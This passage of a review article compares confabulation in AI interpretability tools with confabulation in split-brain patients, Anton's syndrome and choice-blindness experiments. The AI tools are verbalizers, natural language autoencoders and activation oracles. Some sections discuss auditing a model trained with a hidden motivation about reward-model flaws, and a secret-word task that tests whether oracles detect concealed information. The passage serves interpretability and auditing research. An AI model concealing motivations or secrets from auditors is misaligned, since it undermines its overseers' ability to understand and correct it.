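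Li and colleagues checked for this problem on the shuffled people. They asked an ordinary Llama the same question once per layer, without any activations, and again counted a success if any of the answers was correct. Llama scored 19% on sport and 19% on board games, while Patchscopes scored 24% and 27%. Both methods scored almost nothing on food and drink. The mismatch test needs a similar control, in which the verbalizer that learned the fantasy world answers from the activations for a different name.

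The verbalizer might have recovered a name such as "Thexyx Wyryx" from the activations and added the favourite food from its own training, or it might have picked one of the ten foods at random. The guessing rate helps to show how the answer arose, but in both cases the verbalizer invented it and attributed to the target a food that the target had never encountered.

This is the most direct evidence that a language module can describe knowledge its network doesn't have, and the same design could be adapted to vision networks. The evidence is limited because the models were small, each question assumed that the person had a favourite food, and the verbalizer had just been trained on thousands of texts about the fantasy world, which probably made words from those texts unusually likely in its answers.

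### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the Anthropic system introduced at the start, were supposed to tie descriptions more closely to the target. No one asks an NLA a question, so it has no cue from which to guess. Its verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from z alone. If R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training makes the average of

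‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. Always predicting the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after the initial training on summaries, and later training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

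This objective gives some reason to expect the verbalizer to invent less as training goes on. If a description mentions a medieval king and the activation has nothing to do with kings, the reconstructor should rebuild the wrong activation, so the verbalizer should learn to leave the king out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this. Deleting individual true claims from descriptions worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones. However, the effect was noisy, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training.

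Another of their results may help explain why. Deleting a false claim harmed the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text. A wrong name may still indicate to the reconstructor that the text is about a person and that a name comes next. "His name is Kristopher Ellis" could then be nearly as useful for rebuilding the activation as the correct name, and more useful than no name.

### Better reconstruction with more invention

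The Kristopher Ellis example is a real case from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis, followed by two other versions of the name.

Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text the target had processed. They did this for the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and three they trained themselves with the same recipe. They also tried a new training method, Flow-NLA. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

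| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |

A reader model given only one of these same descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 95% of the time, for every NLA in the table. So an NLA's description can be very informative about a text even when it gets most of the particulars wrong.

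Lek and colleagues also followed the three retrained NLAs through training. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common. An index combining these two problems correlated with reconstruction quality at between 0.78 and 0.96. This is a worse result than Anthropic's finding that false claims stayed level, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. Anthropic examined larger Claude models and counted claims that were verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither confirmed nor ruled out.

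That wider definition matters because a claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the target's internal state. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. A check against the text would count the rabbit as unsupported, but Claude then ended its second line with "rabbit".

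The researchers then tested whether the rabbit was part of Claude's plan. They changed the description to mention a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. In about half the attempts, Claude changed its rhyme accordingly, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something that influenced Claude's output, but it also referred to lines of verse that were not in the text.

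The 76% to 93% for the released NLAs is therefore an upper estimate of how much they invent about the target, and nobody knows how far it exceeds the true figure. Misnaming Di'Jonn Grizzell is hard to explain as insight into the model. But auditors most want descriptions of plans, suspicions and expectations, which they can seldom confirm from the text.

### What the reconstructor does not reward

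Flow-NLA addresses a blind spot in the training objective. The original reconstructor has to commit to a single activation, and its best choice depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the description. If every activation has length 1 and μ is that average, the smallest error the reconstructor can expect is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose that activations can point only up, down, left or right, all equally often. The four directions average to zero, and without a description the expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit.

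Lek and colleagues therefore also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and train it to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy copy could equally well be "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" tells the reconstructor that it is "right". Averaged over many levels of noise, this training rewards descriptions for excluding possibilities, even when the average of the remaining possibilities stays the same.

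Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those of the retrained NLAs, and their rate of unsupported claims was 9 to 17 percentage points lower. Most of that difference comes from preventing the rate from rising during training. Flow-NLA's rate stayed near or somewhat below its level after the initial training on summaries, so most of the invention began before reconstruction training. In that initial stage, as in caption training, the verbalizer has to supply details that the activation may not contain.

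Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes a related objection. An NLA's training never compares a true description with a false one, so its descriptions may show which activation they belong to without being right in detail. Denamganaï tested this on one released NLA, using its own reconstructor to score the descriptions. An activation's own description scored higher than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. In a sample of 35, it scored higher than a version rewritten to contain one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing.

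But the test assumes the NLA's original description is true. Given the error rates Lek and colleagues found, many of the originals probably already contained several errors, and the judge had to detect one more. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hoped the reconstructor could check individual claims.

### Do the descriptions help auditors?

The best defence of NLAs is that researchers have used them to discover things they could then confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the message gave any obvious hint of it. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original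 language.

The audit of the model with a hidden motivation, mentioned earlier, is harder to interpret. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named this study, although the NLA's training data contained none of these documents. But the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what the model had learned about the study. Li and colleagues identified this ambiguity.

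It may not matter much to an auditor whether the verbalizer drew on the activations or on what it had learned in training, since the knowledge belongs to the audited model in either case. Some evidence also suggests that the activations contributed. An NLA for a later layer mentioned several of the model's specific biases, but not the reward models behind them. If the verbalizer had relied only on what it had learned in training, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

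In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal things a model can't report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations seem to contain clues that Qwen uses to predict the next word but doesn't use when asked directly. However, the verbalizer may have combined scattered clues into a conclusion that Qwen had never reached, which would be extraction.

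Bazzani and Mossing cite a negative result from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who tested whether explanations help to predict if an edit to the prompt will change a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other methods that use activations did no better than a baseline that had only the transcript. Even an accurate description of the activations adds little when the text alone allows an equally good prediction.

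### Paying for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. After the usual training, they ran 50 more rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description. It compared claims about the text with the text, and claims about what would come next with continuations that Qwen had written. Accuracy improved substantially and, apart from one test, the other measures of usefulness didn't get meaningfully worse.

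Bazzani and Mossing found that penalizing false claims throughout training reduced them mainly by making the NLA's descriptions vaguer and more hedged, not more informative. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". If the activation doesn't identify the university, leaving it out is more faithful than naming the wrong one.

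The reward also doesn't supervise the claims that matter most to auditors, which are those about the model's inner state. Claude's instructions gave these claims no credit and no penalty, because Claude couldn't verify them. This pushes the NLA towards saying what a reader of the text would say, much like the human simulator in the vault example.

The NLA got worse on only one test after the accuracy training, and that result fits this concern. In the test, researchers artificially add a concept to a model's activations, and a good verbalizer should mention it even though it appears nowhere in the text. The NLA mentioned such concepts less often after the training, possibly because it had learned to keep closer to the text and so reported less of what is only in the activations.

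### Secret words and confidence

Verbalizers can sometimes convey a fact they haven't learned. Torrielli and colleagues used twenty versions of each target model, with each version trained to hint at one secret word, such as "blue", without ever writing it. An activation oracle then received a version's activations and had to name its word. The oracle's prompt was the same for all twenty words, so without the activations no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

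The four oracles named the right word in 22% to 43% of cases. They must have got it from the activations, because the text never contained the word and the oracles hadn't learned which word belonged to which target. The secrets were ordinary words, unlike "Veloria", and the questions encouraged the target to draw on its secret. These differences may explain why oracles succeeded here when verbalizers failed on the fantasy people.

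An oracle that is wrong more than half the time would be more useful if readers could tell which of its answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence, three of which are in the table. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a measure at 0.5 is no better than chance at telling them apart.

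| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement between 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of all 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. Comparing the probabilities of the candidate words worked much better. It also produced more right answers, because most wrong answers had been generic words such as "secret" or "password". Kim and Moon similarly found that the probabilities of vision-language models contained information about the models' weaknesses that their statements didn't.

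An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't list the candidates in advance, but can still ask several times and check whether the answers agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers on the secret-word task were right 46.6% of the time. In the cases where at least eight out of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these were only 19.4% of all cases.

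Agreement would probably not catch a confabulation that comes from a strong prior. The LatentQA verbalizer matched the original countries of the shuffled people 94% of the time, so it would presumably call Mohammad Aziz Pakistani repeatedly. The secret-word task has few such cases, because nothing in the prompt makes a particular wrong word seem obviously right. Before auditors rely on agreement, someone should test it on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

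Training can also discourage oracles from relying on the text. Bauer and colleagues thought the LatentQA questions rewarded guessing, because the activations often didn't contain the answers. They instead cut a model's written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received activations only from the first part. This was the most effective of their changes, although they say their oracles still frequently invent details.

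### Does a model explain itself best?

A verbalizer may have an advantage if it starts as a copy of its target. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training five models to explain the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature here is a direction in the activations that becomes active for certain inputs, such as names of cities. The correct descriptions came from a separate procedure that records which inputs activate each feature, so an explainer couldn't tell what a given feature meant from general knowledge alone.

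The copy of Llama-3.1-8B generally explained these features better than the other models, including a Llama with 70 billion weights. Models more similar to the target tended to do better. The same advantage appeared when models had to predict how changing an activation would affect the output. In a third task, about whether a hint had influenced an answer, Qwen did better than Llama overall, but each model explained itself better than it explained the other.

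Li, Guo and colleagues call this privileged access. It needn't involve anything like introspection, because a copy already uses the same directions to represent the same things, whereas a different model first has to learn to translate them. But the copy also contains nearly all the same information as the target, so when it describes a fact correctly, it is especially hard to tell which of the two models the fact came from.

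A graft has the opposite problem, because its language module and its perception network never shared a format. This mismatch can be a severe problem even between two language models. When Li and colleagues used LatentQA to train Ministral to describe Llama's activations, it scored zero on currencies, while a copy of Llama scored 79%. Given Llama's activations for a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral fluently answered that the dish came from Japan. Li and colleagues caution that better training might have helped.

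## What do brain patients say about things their speech areas cannot reach?

In most people, speech depends mainly on areas in the left half of the brain. Surgery or injury can stop these areas from receiving information about sights, feelings or decisions processed elsewhere in the brain. When asked about such things, some patients say they don't know. Others answer fluently but wrongly, and doctors can sometimes prove the error immediately because the patient's hand points to the right answer.

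### How to show a picture to half of a brain

The two halves of the brain, or hemispheres, communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Surgeons cut this bundle in a few patients with severe epilepsy that drugs don't control, to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. Some surgeons also cut the smaller bridges between them. The patients seem so ordinary afterwards that researchers in the 1940s reported no effect on their abilities.

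*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* (2020) recounts how Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, studied this puzzle in cats and monkeys. Animals with a cut corpus callosum also behaved normally, so Sperry designed tasks in which information reached only one hemisphere. For vision, this required a second cut where the nerves from the two eyes cross.

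In people, the layout of the visual system makes the second cut unnecessary. Whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right goes to the left hemisphere. Experimenters therefore ask the patient to stare at a dot, and they flash a picture to one side of it. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) seated their patient about a metre from a screen and showed each picture for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand. The patient's speech and right hand therefore mostly indicate what reached the left hemisphere, and the left hand indicates what reached the right hemisphere.

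Michael Gazzaniga was Sperry's student when he tested the first of these patients, W.J., in the early 1960s. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), he recalls that W.J. easily described pictures on either side before the operation. A month after it, W.J. could still describe pictures on the right but couldn't describe anything on the left. When Gazzaniga asked him to point instead, he did well on the left too. Touch works similarly. Michael Miller of UC Santa Barbara gives the example of a patient with a comb in the left hand who, when told to use the object, runs it through their hair.

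Patients who say that they saw nothing on the left are underreporting what their brains have processed. This is not confabulation, because they are not inventing anything. Patients invented answers when researchers asked a different kind of question.

### The claw and the snow

Researchers studied split-brain patients for many years before they thought to ask "Why did you do that?" after the left hand responded. The most famous reply came from a boy known as P.S., who had surgery to cut his corpus callosum in January 1976. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe his reply in *The Integrated Mind* (1978).

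1. P.S. looked at a dot in the middle of the screen.
2. The experimenters flashed a chicken's claw to the right of the dot and a snow scene to the left. The claw went to his left hemisphere and the snow to his right.
3. P.S. then looked at a set of picture cards and pointed to the ones that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel.
4. The experimenters asked him why he had chosen those cards.

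P.S. replied that he had seen a claw and picked the chicken, and that "you have to clean out the chicken shed with a shovel". Gazzaniga words the reply a little differently in later accounts, such as a caption on a Planetary Society page, but the explanation is the same.

Both choices made sense, since people use shovels to clear snow. But only the right hemisphere had received the snow scene. P.S.'s speech areas had received the claw, and he could see both of his hands and the cards they were pointing to. His explanation fits all of that information but is wrong about why his left hand chose the shovel. He could have said he didn't know, but Gazzaniga writes in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998) that the explanation came "quick as a flash".

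Another test of P.S. hints at how such answers arise. The experimenters flashed the word "rub" to his right hemisphere, and he rubbed the back of his head with his left hand. When they asked what the word was, he said "itch", a sensible guess that anyone watching him could have made.

Answers like these led Gazzaniga to propose the left-hemisphere "interpreter" mentioned at the start. He thinks everyone has one, and that the operation only makes its mistakes visible. As further evidence, he describes George Wolford's guessing game, in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order. People look for a pattern and match their guesses to the frequencies. As with the elephants and hippos earlier, this makes them right only 68% of the time, instead of the 80% they would get by always choosing the top. In split-brain patients, the right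 hemisphere settles on the top, while the left keeps searching for a pattern. The left hemisphere also produces more false memories when patients are tested on recognising things they saw before.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that one system causes all three effects. A tendency to look for patterns in flashing lights might have little to do with explaining why a hand picked a shovel.

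### An unusual patient

P.S. was a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere, according to LeDoux and colleagues, had more language than that of any split-brain patient before him. It couldn't produce speech, but it could answer questions by spelling with Scrabble letters. The researchers read out questions with the key word missing and flashed that word to the right hemisphere. P.S. couldn't say what the word was, but he spelled "Paul" when asked who he was and "automobile race" when asked what job he would choose. When he spoke, he usually said he wanted to be a draftsman.

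LeDoux and colleagues warned that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does. Gazzaniga later wrote in Scientific American that most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language and that his own first three cases were unusual. The claw experiment requires a right hemisphere that can follow the instructions and connect snow with a shovel. A patient whose right hemisphere can't do that will never make a correct choice with the left hand for the experimenters to ask about.

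Gazzaniga and LeDoux wrote that P.S. gave explanations of this kind on trial after trial. But people usually retell only one exchange, with no figures for how often he, or anyone else, answered "I don't know". The missing figures are a serious gap in the evidence for a claim about what the left hemisphere always does.

### Does anything get across?

The claw experiment is convincing only if the snow scene didn't reach P.S.'s speech areas by some other route. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) casts doubt on such assumptions. As expected, two patients whose scans showed a completely severed corpus callosum couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they noticed things anywhere in their field of vision, and recognised their location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they responded with the left hand, with the right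 hand or aloud, even on trials where they felt confident. *Split brain* concludes that the operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

Twelve researchers from both sides of the resulting dispute later agreed in a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), that patients can detect and locate things across the whole visual field and report them verbally. When patients in the early studies said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they had seen something but couldn't identify or name it, which would make even these classic denials less mistaken than they seemed.

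The reviewers disagree about how the information gets across, and they discuss three possible routes:

- Deeper parts of the brain, which the operation leaves connected, may carry some information between the hemispheres.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, so a hand may respond to a picture that never crossed over.
- One hemisphere may pick up cues from what the other makes the body do, such as a small movement of the eyes or face. Researchers call this cross-cueing.

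An experiment with drawings shows that same-side control can easily mislead researchers. Gazzaniga and a colleague flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraping tool, not a tall building. The two hemispheres had taken turns drawing with the same hand, so the words were combined on the paper and not in his brain.

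Cross-cueing is especially relevant to spoken answers. When Gazzaniga flashed a green light to the left of a patient, N.G., and asked her for the colour, she might guess "red", give a little twitch and then change her answer. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe a patient, L.B., who could correctly name digits from 2 to 9 shown on his left. He took longer for larger digits, and he admitted that he counted silently until one "stood out". This method takes time and needs a short list of possible answers. Volz and colleagues point out that, for their experiments with spoken answers, Pinto and colleagues didn't report reaction times, which could have revealed something similar.

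Pinto and colleagues themselves found that performance depended on the type of picture task. According to de Haan and colleagues, one patient matched pictures with words much better when the pictures were on the right, and matched pictures with other pictures better when they were on the left. Volz and colleagues take the findings to mean that information about a picture's location crosses easily between the hemispheres, but information about its identity doesn't. On that reading, the findings don't undermine the claw experiment, because P.S. would have needed to identify the snow, not just notice that something had appeared on the left.

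The reviewers agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. The question about confabulation doesn't depend on the answer, because P.S.'s explanation was wrong either way, provided that he didn't base it on the snow.

### New patients

Few surgeons perform the full operation today, and Yair Pinto describes the remaining patients as "rapidly decreasing in numbers" in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), so a new group of patients in Germany is valuable. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three people with a completely cut corpus callosum (TJ, NR and LJ) and one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre intact at the back. Each cell of the table gives the score for trials that needed only one hemisphere, then the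 score for trials that needed both.

| Task | TJ | NR | LJ | BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter is showing | 3/3, 0/3 | 4/5, 2/5 | – | 4/4, 4/4 |
| Indicate where a touch was | 26/26, 4/30 | 7/8, 3/8 | 3/4, 0/3 | 10/10, 10/10 |
| Name an object held in the hand | 6/6, 0/1 | 5/5, 3/5 | 4/5, 1/5 | 5/5, 4/5 |

The three complete cases show the classic pattern, which Bekir and colleagues present as evidence against Pinto's account. TJ's scores for touch are very clear. Other results are less clear, because the tests were short and the researchers counted any score that wasn't significantly above chance as a failure. For example, NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which counted as a failure (p = 0.058), while BT named four of five, which counted as a success (p = 0.007). NR also followed spoken instructions with his left hand nearly as well as with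 his right.

TJ gave two new examples of mistaken explanations. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although in another test she could show where they had touched that hand. Later, when she couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, she said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues link this to the interpreter but call the observation anecdotal, since TJ made only two attempts with her right hand.

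BT showed no sign of disconnection, and brain scans of the same group also indicate that a small remnant of the corpus callosum can keep the hemispheres fully integrated (Santander and colleagues, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*). Surgeons in the 1960s and 1970s had no MRI scans to check whether they had left such a remnant, so incomplete cuts could explain some of the differences between early patients.

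Decades of work by several laboratories support the finding that, after a complete cut, many patients can respond by hand to things they can't name. The evidence that patients invent reasons for what the left hand does is much weaker. It comes mainly from P.S. and a few later patients, and the reports mostly give examples without saying how often this happens. The interpreter is a hypothesis that explains those examples, and researchers could accept all of them without believing that a single system produces the explanations.

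### Colour names without colours

Before P.S.'s shovel test, the neurologist Norman Geschwind had described a simpler mismatch. His *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (1965) revived a nineteenth-century idea that some symptoms come from broken connections between brain areas rather than damage to the areas themselves. In one of his examples, a stroke destroys the left visual area and the back of the corpus callosum. The patient still sees the left half of a scene with the right hemisphere, but the visual information can't reach the speech areas by its usual path. Such patients can write but can't read what they have written, and many can't name colours.

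In 1966, Geschwind and Michael Fusillo described a 58-year-old man who could match and sort colours, passed a standard test for colour blindness, and could say from memory what colour a banana is. But when they showed him a colour and asked for its name, he usually gave the wrong one, and when they named a colour, he couldn't point to it. His colour vision and colour vocabulary both worked, but the link between them was missing.

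The man was wrong about what was in front of him, whereas P.S. correctly named what he had seen but was wrong about his reasons. The man could also tell from the question what kind of word to answer with. Someone asked "What colour is this?" knows to name a colour, so even a baseless answer sounds like a description of something seen.

Geschwind thought such patients confused doctors because the doctors asked why someone who could see a colour, and could speak, didn't say what it was. In his view, the doctors were wrongly assuming that the same part of the brain processes the colour and produces the answer. He suggested that speech areas cut off from their normal input may respond to whatever stray activity reaches them, so patients give a name instead of admitting they don't know.

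The theory does not easily explain why the same patients can often name objects. Geschwind proposed that seeing a cup also evokes how it feels to hold one, and that this information can cross through the undamaged front of the corpus callosum. Colours have no feel, so they cannot take this route. This explanation is plausible, but strokes seldom damage exactly one connection, and some patients with the same reading problem name colours without difficulty. Individual cases of patients who can see colours but not name them correctly are well documented, but Geschwind's account of where the wrong names come from is more speculative.

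### Blind people who say they can see

P.S. and the man with the colours had abilities that their words didn't reflect, whereas people with Anton's syndrome describe an ability they have lost. Damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain leaves people blind, although their eyes still work, and some of them say they can see. They may describe a doctor's clothes wrongly or walk into furniture, then blame bad light or not having their glasses.

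The Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton reported the best-known early case at the end of the nineteenth century. Ursula Mercz, a 56-year-old seamstress, didn't notice that she had lost her sight, though she complained about her difficulty in finding words. Her unawareness was therefore specific to her blindness, since she could still recognise that something else was wrong with her.

Most people who go blind in this way know it. Aldrich, Alessi and colleagues (1987) reviewed 25 patients with this kind of blindness and found that only three denied being blind. So losing visual information doesn't by itself make people claim to see, and any explanation of why some do must include another cause.

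Geschwind's idea about stray activity is one possible explanation. If the eyes fail but the visual areas survive, those areas can still signal darkness, and the person reports being blind. If the visual areas are gone or disconnected, the speech areas get no such signal. Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak proposed another explanation in *Imagery without Perception* (1995). Their patient had lost almost all of her brain's main visual area but could still form mental images. She seemed to mistake these images for sight, so a sound or a touch could lead her to "see" the object she had heard or felt, and her description could even be right.

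A third possibility is that patients who deny their blindness also have damage to whatever normally checks such beliefs. Careful testing is difficult because many patients are confused or have poor memories, and in some the denial fades within days or weeks. The syndrome is well established after more than a century of reports, but its cause remains uncertain. The detailed studies that might identify the cause involve one or two patients each.

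### Four identical pairs of stockings

People without brain damage can also give mistaken reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers who picked each pair as the best was, from left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. If position made no difference, a spread this uneven would occur only once or twice in a hundred such surveys.

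When asked for their reasons, people mentioned things like the knit or the workmanship, but nobody mentioned the position. The researchers also asked directly whether the position could have had an effect, and nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look at the interviewer.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across all categories, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the words when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

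Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes what, so their explanations are right when the theories are right. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants judge a job applicant and say how much each piece of information in her file had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how much such information would influence someone. The two groups gave very similar answers. So when someone explains their own behaviour correctly, that is weak evidence of inside knowledge if a stranger would have given the same explanation.

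Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that the researchers had learned about the influences by comparing groups, while each participant had experienced only one condition and couldn't make that comparison. Another problem with the stocking study is that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one, in which case position affected their choice only through the order of inspection. A shopper who said that the last pair had seemed a little smoother might then have been accurately describing the impression that decided their choice. Newell and Shanks (2014) raised similar objections in a long review of research on unconscious influences.

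Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) agreed that people are poor at explaining their behaviour after the fact, but argued that they are much better at reporting what they are currently attending to. Someone who talks through a puzzle while solving it can give a useful record of the steps. The experiments give good evidence that people overlook real influences on their choices and offer plausible reasons instead, but they don't show that people have no access to their own thinking.

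### Defending a choice they did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided some of these objections in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), because the participants themselves had made the choice that they later contradicted. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it.

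The experimenter used a card trick three times per participant to hand over the face that the participant had rejected. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of the 354 usable trials with a switch. Including every case in which someone later claimed to have noticed something odd raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants were no more likely to notice the switch when the two faces looked less alike.

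Most participants explained the choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the rejected face. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers compared these explanations with those for ordinary trials and found no differences in how emotional, specific or certain they were. Afterwards, they asked the participants who had noticed nothing whether they would detect such a switch in an imaginary experiment, and 84% said they would.

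The earrings can't have been the reason for the man's choice, so this is a much clearer demonstration than the stockings. But it tells us less about ordinary trials. The explanations from both kinds of trial might sound alike because people invent their reasons in both, or because they describe the photograph in their hand, which on ordinary trials does show the features that attracted them. Choosing between two strangers' faces is also a trivial decision that few people would bother to remember.

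A later experiment suggests that people can do better with help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants detected the switch in 80% of those cases. Whatever they recovered was evidently available to them, although they wouldn't normally have looked for it.

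### What makes a claim a confabulation?

Doctors first used the word "confabulation" mainly for patients with memory disorders, who might describe yesterday's trip to the office after weeks in hospital. The philosopher William Hirstein wanted a definition that would also cover split-brain patients, Anton's syndrome and perhaps healthy people. In *Brain Fiction* (2005), he proposes that a person confabulates if and only if all six of these conditions hold:

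1. The person claims something.
2. The person believes it.
3. The thought behind the claim is ill-grounded.
4. The person doesn't know that it is ill-grounded.
5. The person should know that it is ill-grounded.
6. The person is confident about it.

The second condition excludes lies, and the last excludes guesses that the speaker offers as guesses. N.G.'s "red" probably fails the last condition, since she was ready to change her answer. The colour-naming patient's answers count only if he felt sure of them, and a list of his errors doesn't show whether he did.

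For Hirstein, a confabulator's thought must be ill-grounded, but it can be true. Suppose Gazzaniga and LeDoux had flashed a picture of a dirty chicken shed to P.S.'s right hemisphere instead of the snow. His left hand might have chosen the shovel for the reason he gave. His explanation would then have been true, but he would still have been confabulating, because his speech areas would have had no more information about the shed than they had about the snow.

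Hirstein also proposes that confabulation requires two failures. First, damage to perception or memory produces a bad answer or leaves a gap. Then the processes that should reject the answer, which he places largely in the front of the brain, fail. This would explain why most people with damage to their visual areas know they are blind. The proposal fits P.S. less easily, because surgeons had cut the connection between his hemispheres, not the front of his brain. One could reply that the checking processes in his left hemisphere worked normally but had nothing to check the explanation against. But then it is unclear in what sense he "should" have known better.

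The same difficulty arises with the healthy participants. The man with the earrings made a confident claim that he presumably believed and that had nothing to do with his choice. Most people missed the switch, so he doesn't meet the "should know" condition if it means that a normally functioning person would know. He does meet it if it means that he had seen both faces and could have remembered which one he preferred. Petitmengin's result favours the second reading, because guided participants usually noticed the switch.

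## How well does the comparison with these patients hold?

Split-brain patients are a poor match for a language module that describes abilities its network doesn't have, although they are the usual comparison for modules that invent things. The right hemisphere of one such patient, P.S., recognised the snow, and he showed this by choosing the shovel with his left hand, but the information didn't reach the areas that produce speech. When a language module names hippos and its vision network can't tell them from elephants, the network has no recognition to pass on.

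### Two questions about the silent system

We can sort the cases by whether the silent system, such as the right hemisphere or the vision network, has the knowledge, and by whether the information reaches the system that produces the words.

| Silent system has the knowledge? | Information reaches the speaking system? | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Most people naming what they see | The CLIP graft naming elephants; a model calling a blue banana yellow |
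| Yes | No | P.S. and the snow; the man who misnamed colours | Verbalizers that missed what the target had learned about invented people |
| No | No | Anton's syndrome, on the usual account | A verbalizer attributing facts about invented people to a target that had never learned them; a graft naming hippos its network can't distinguish |
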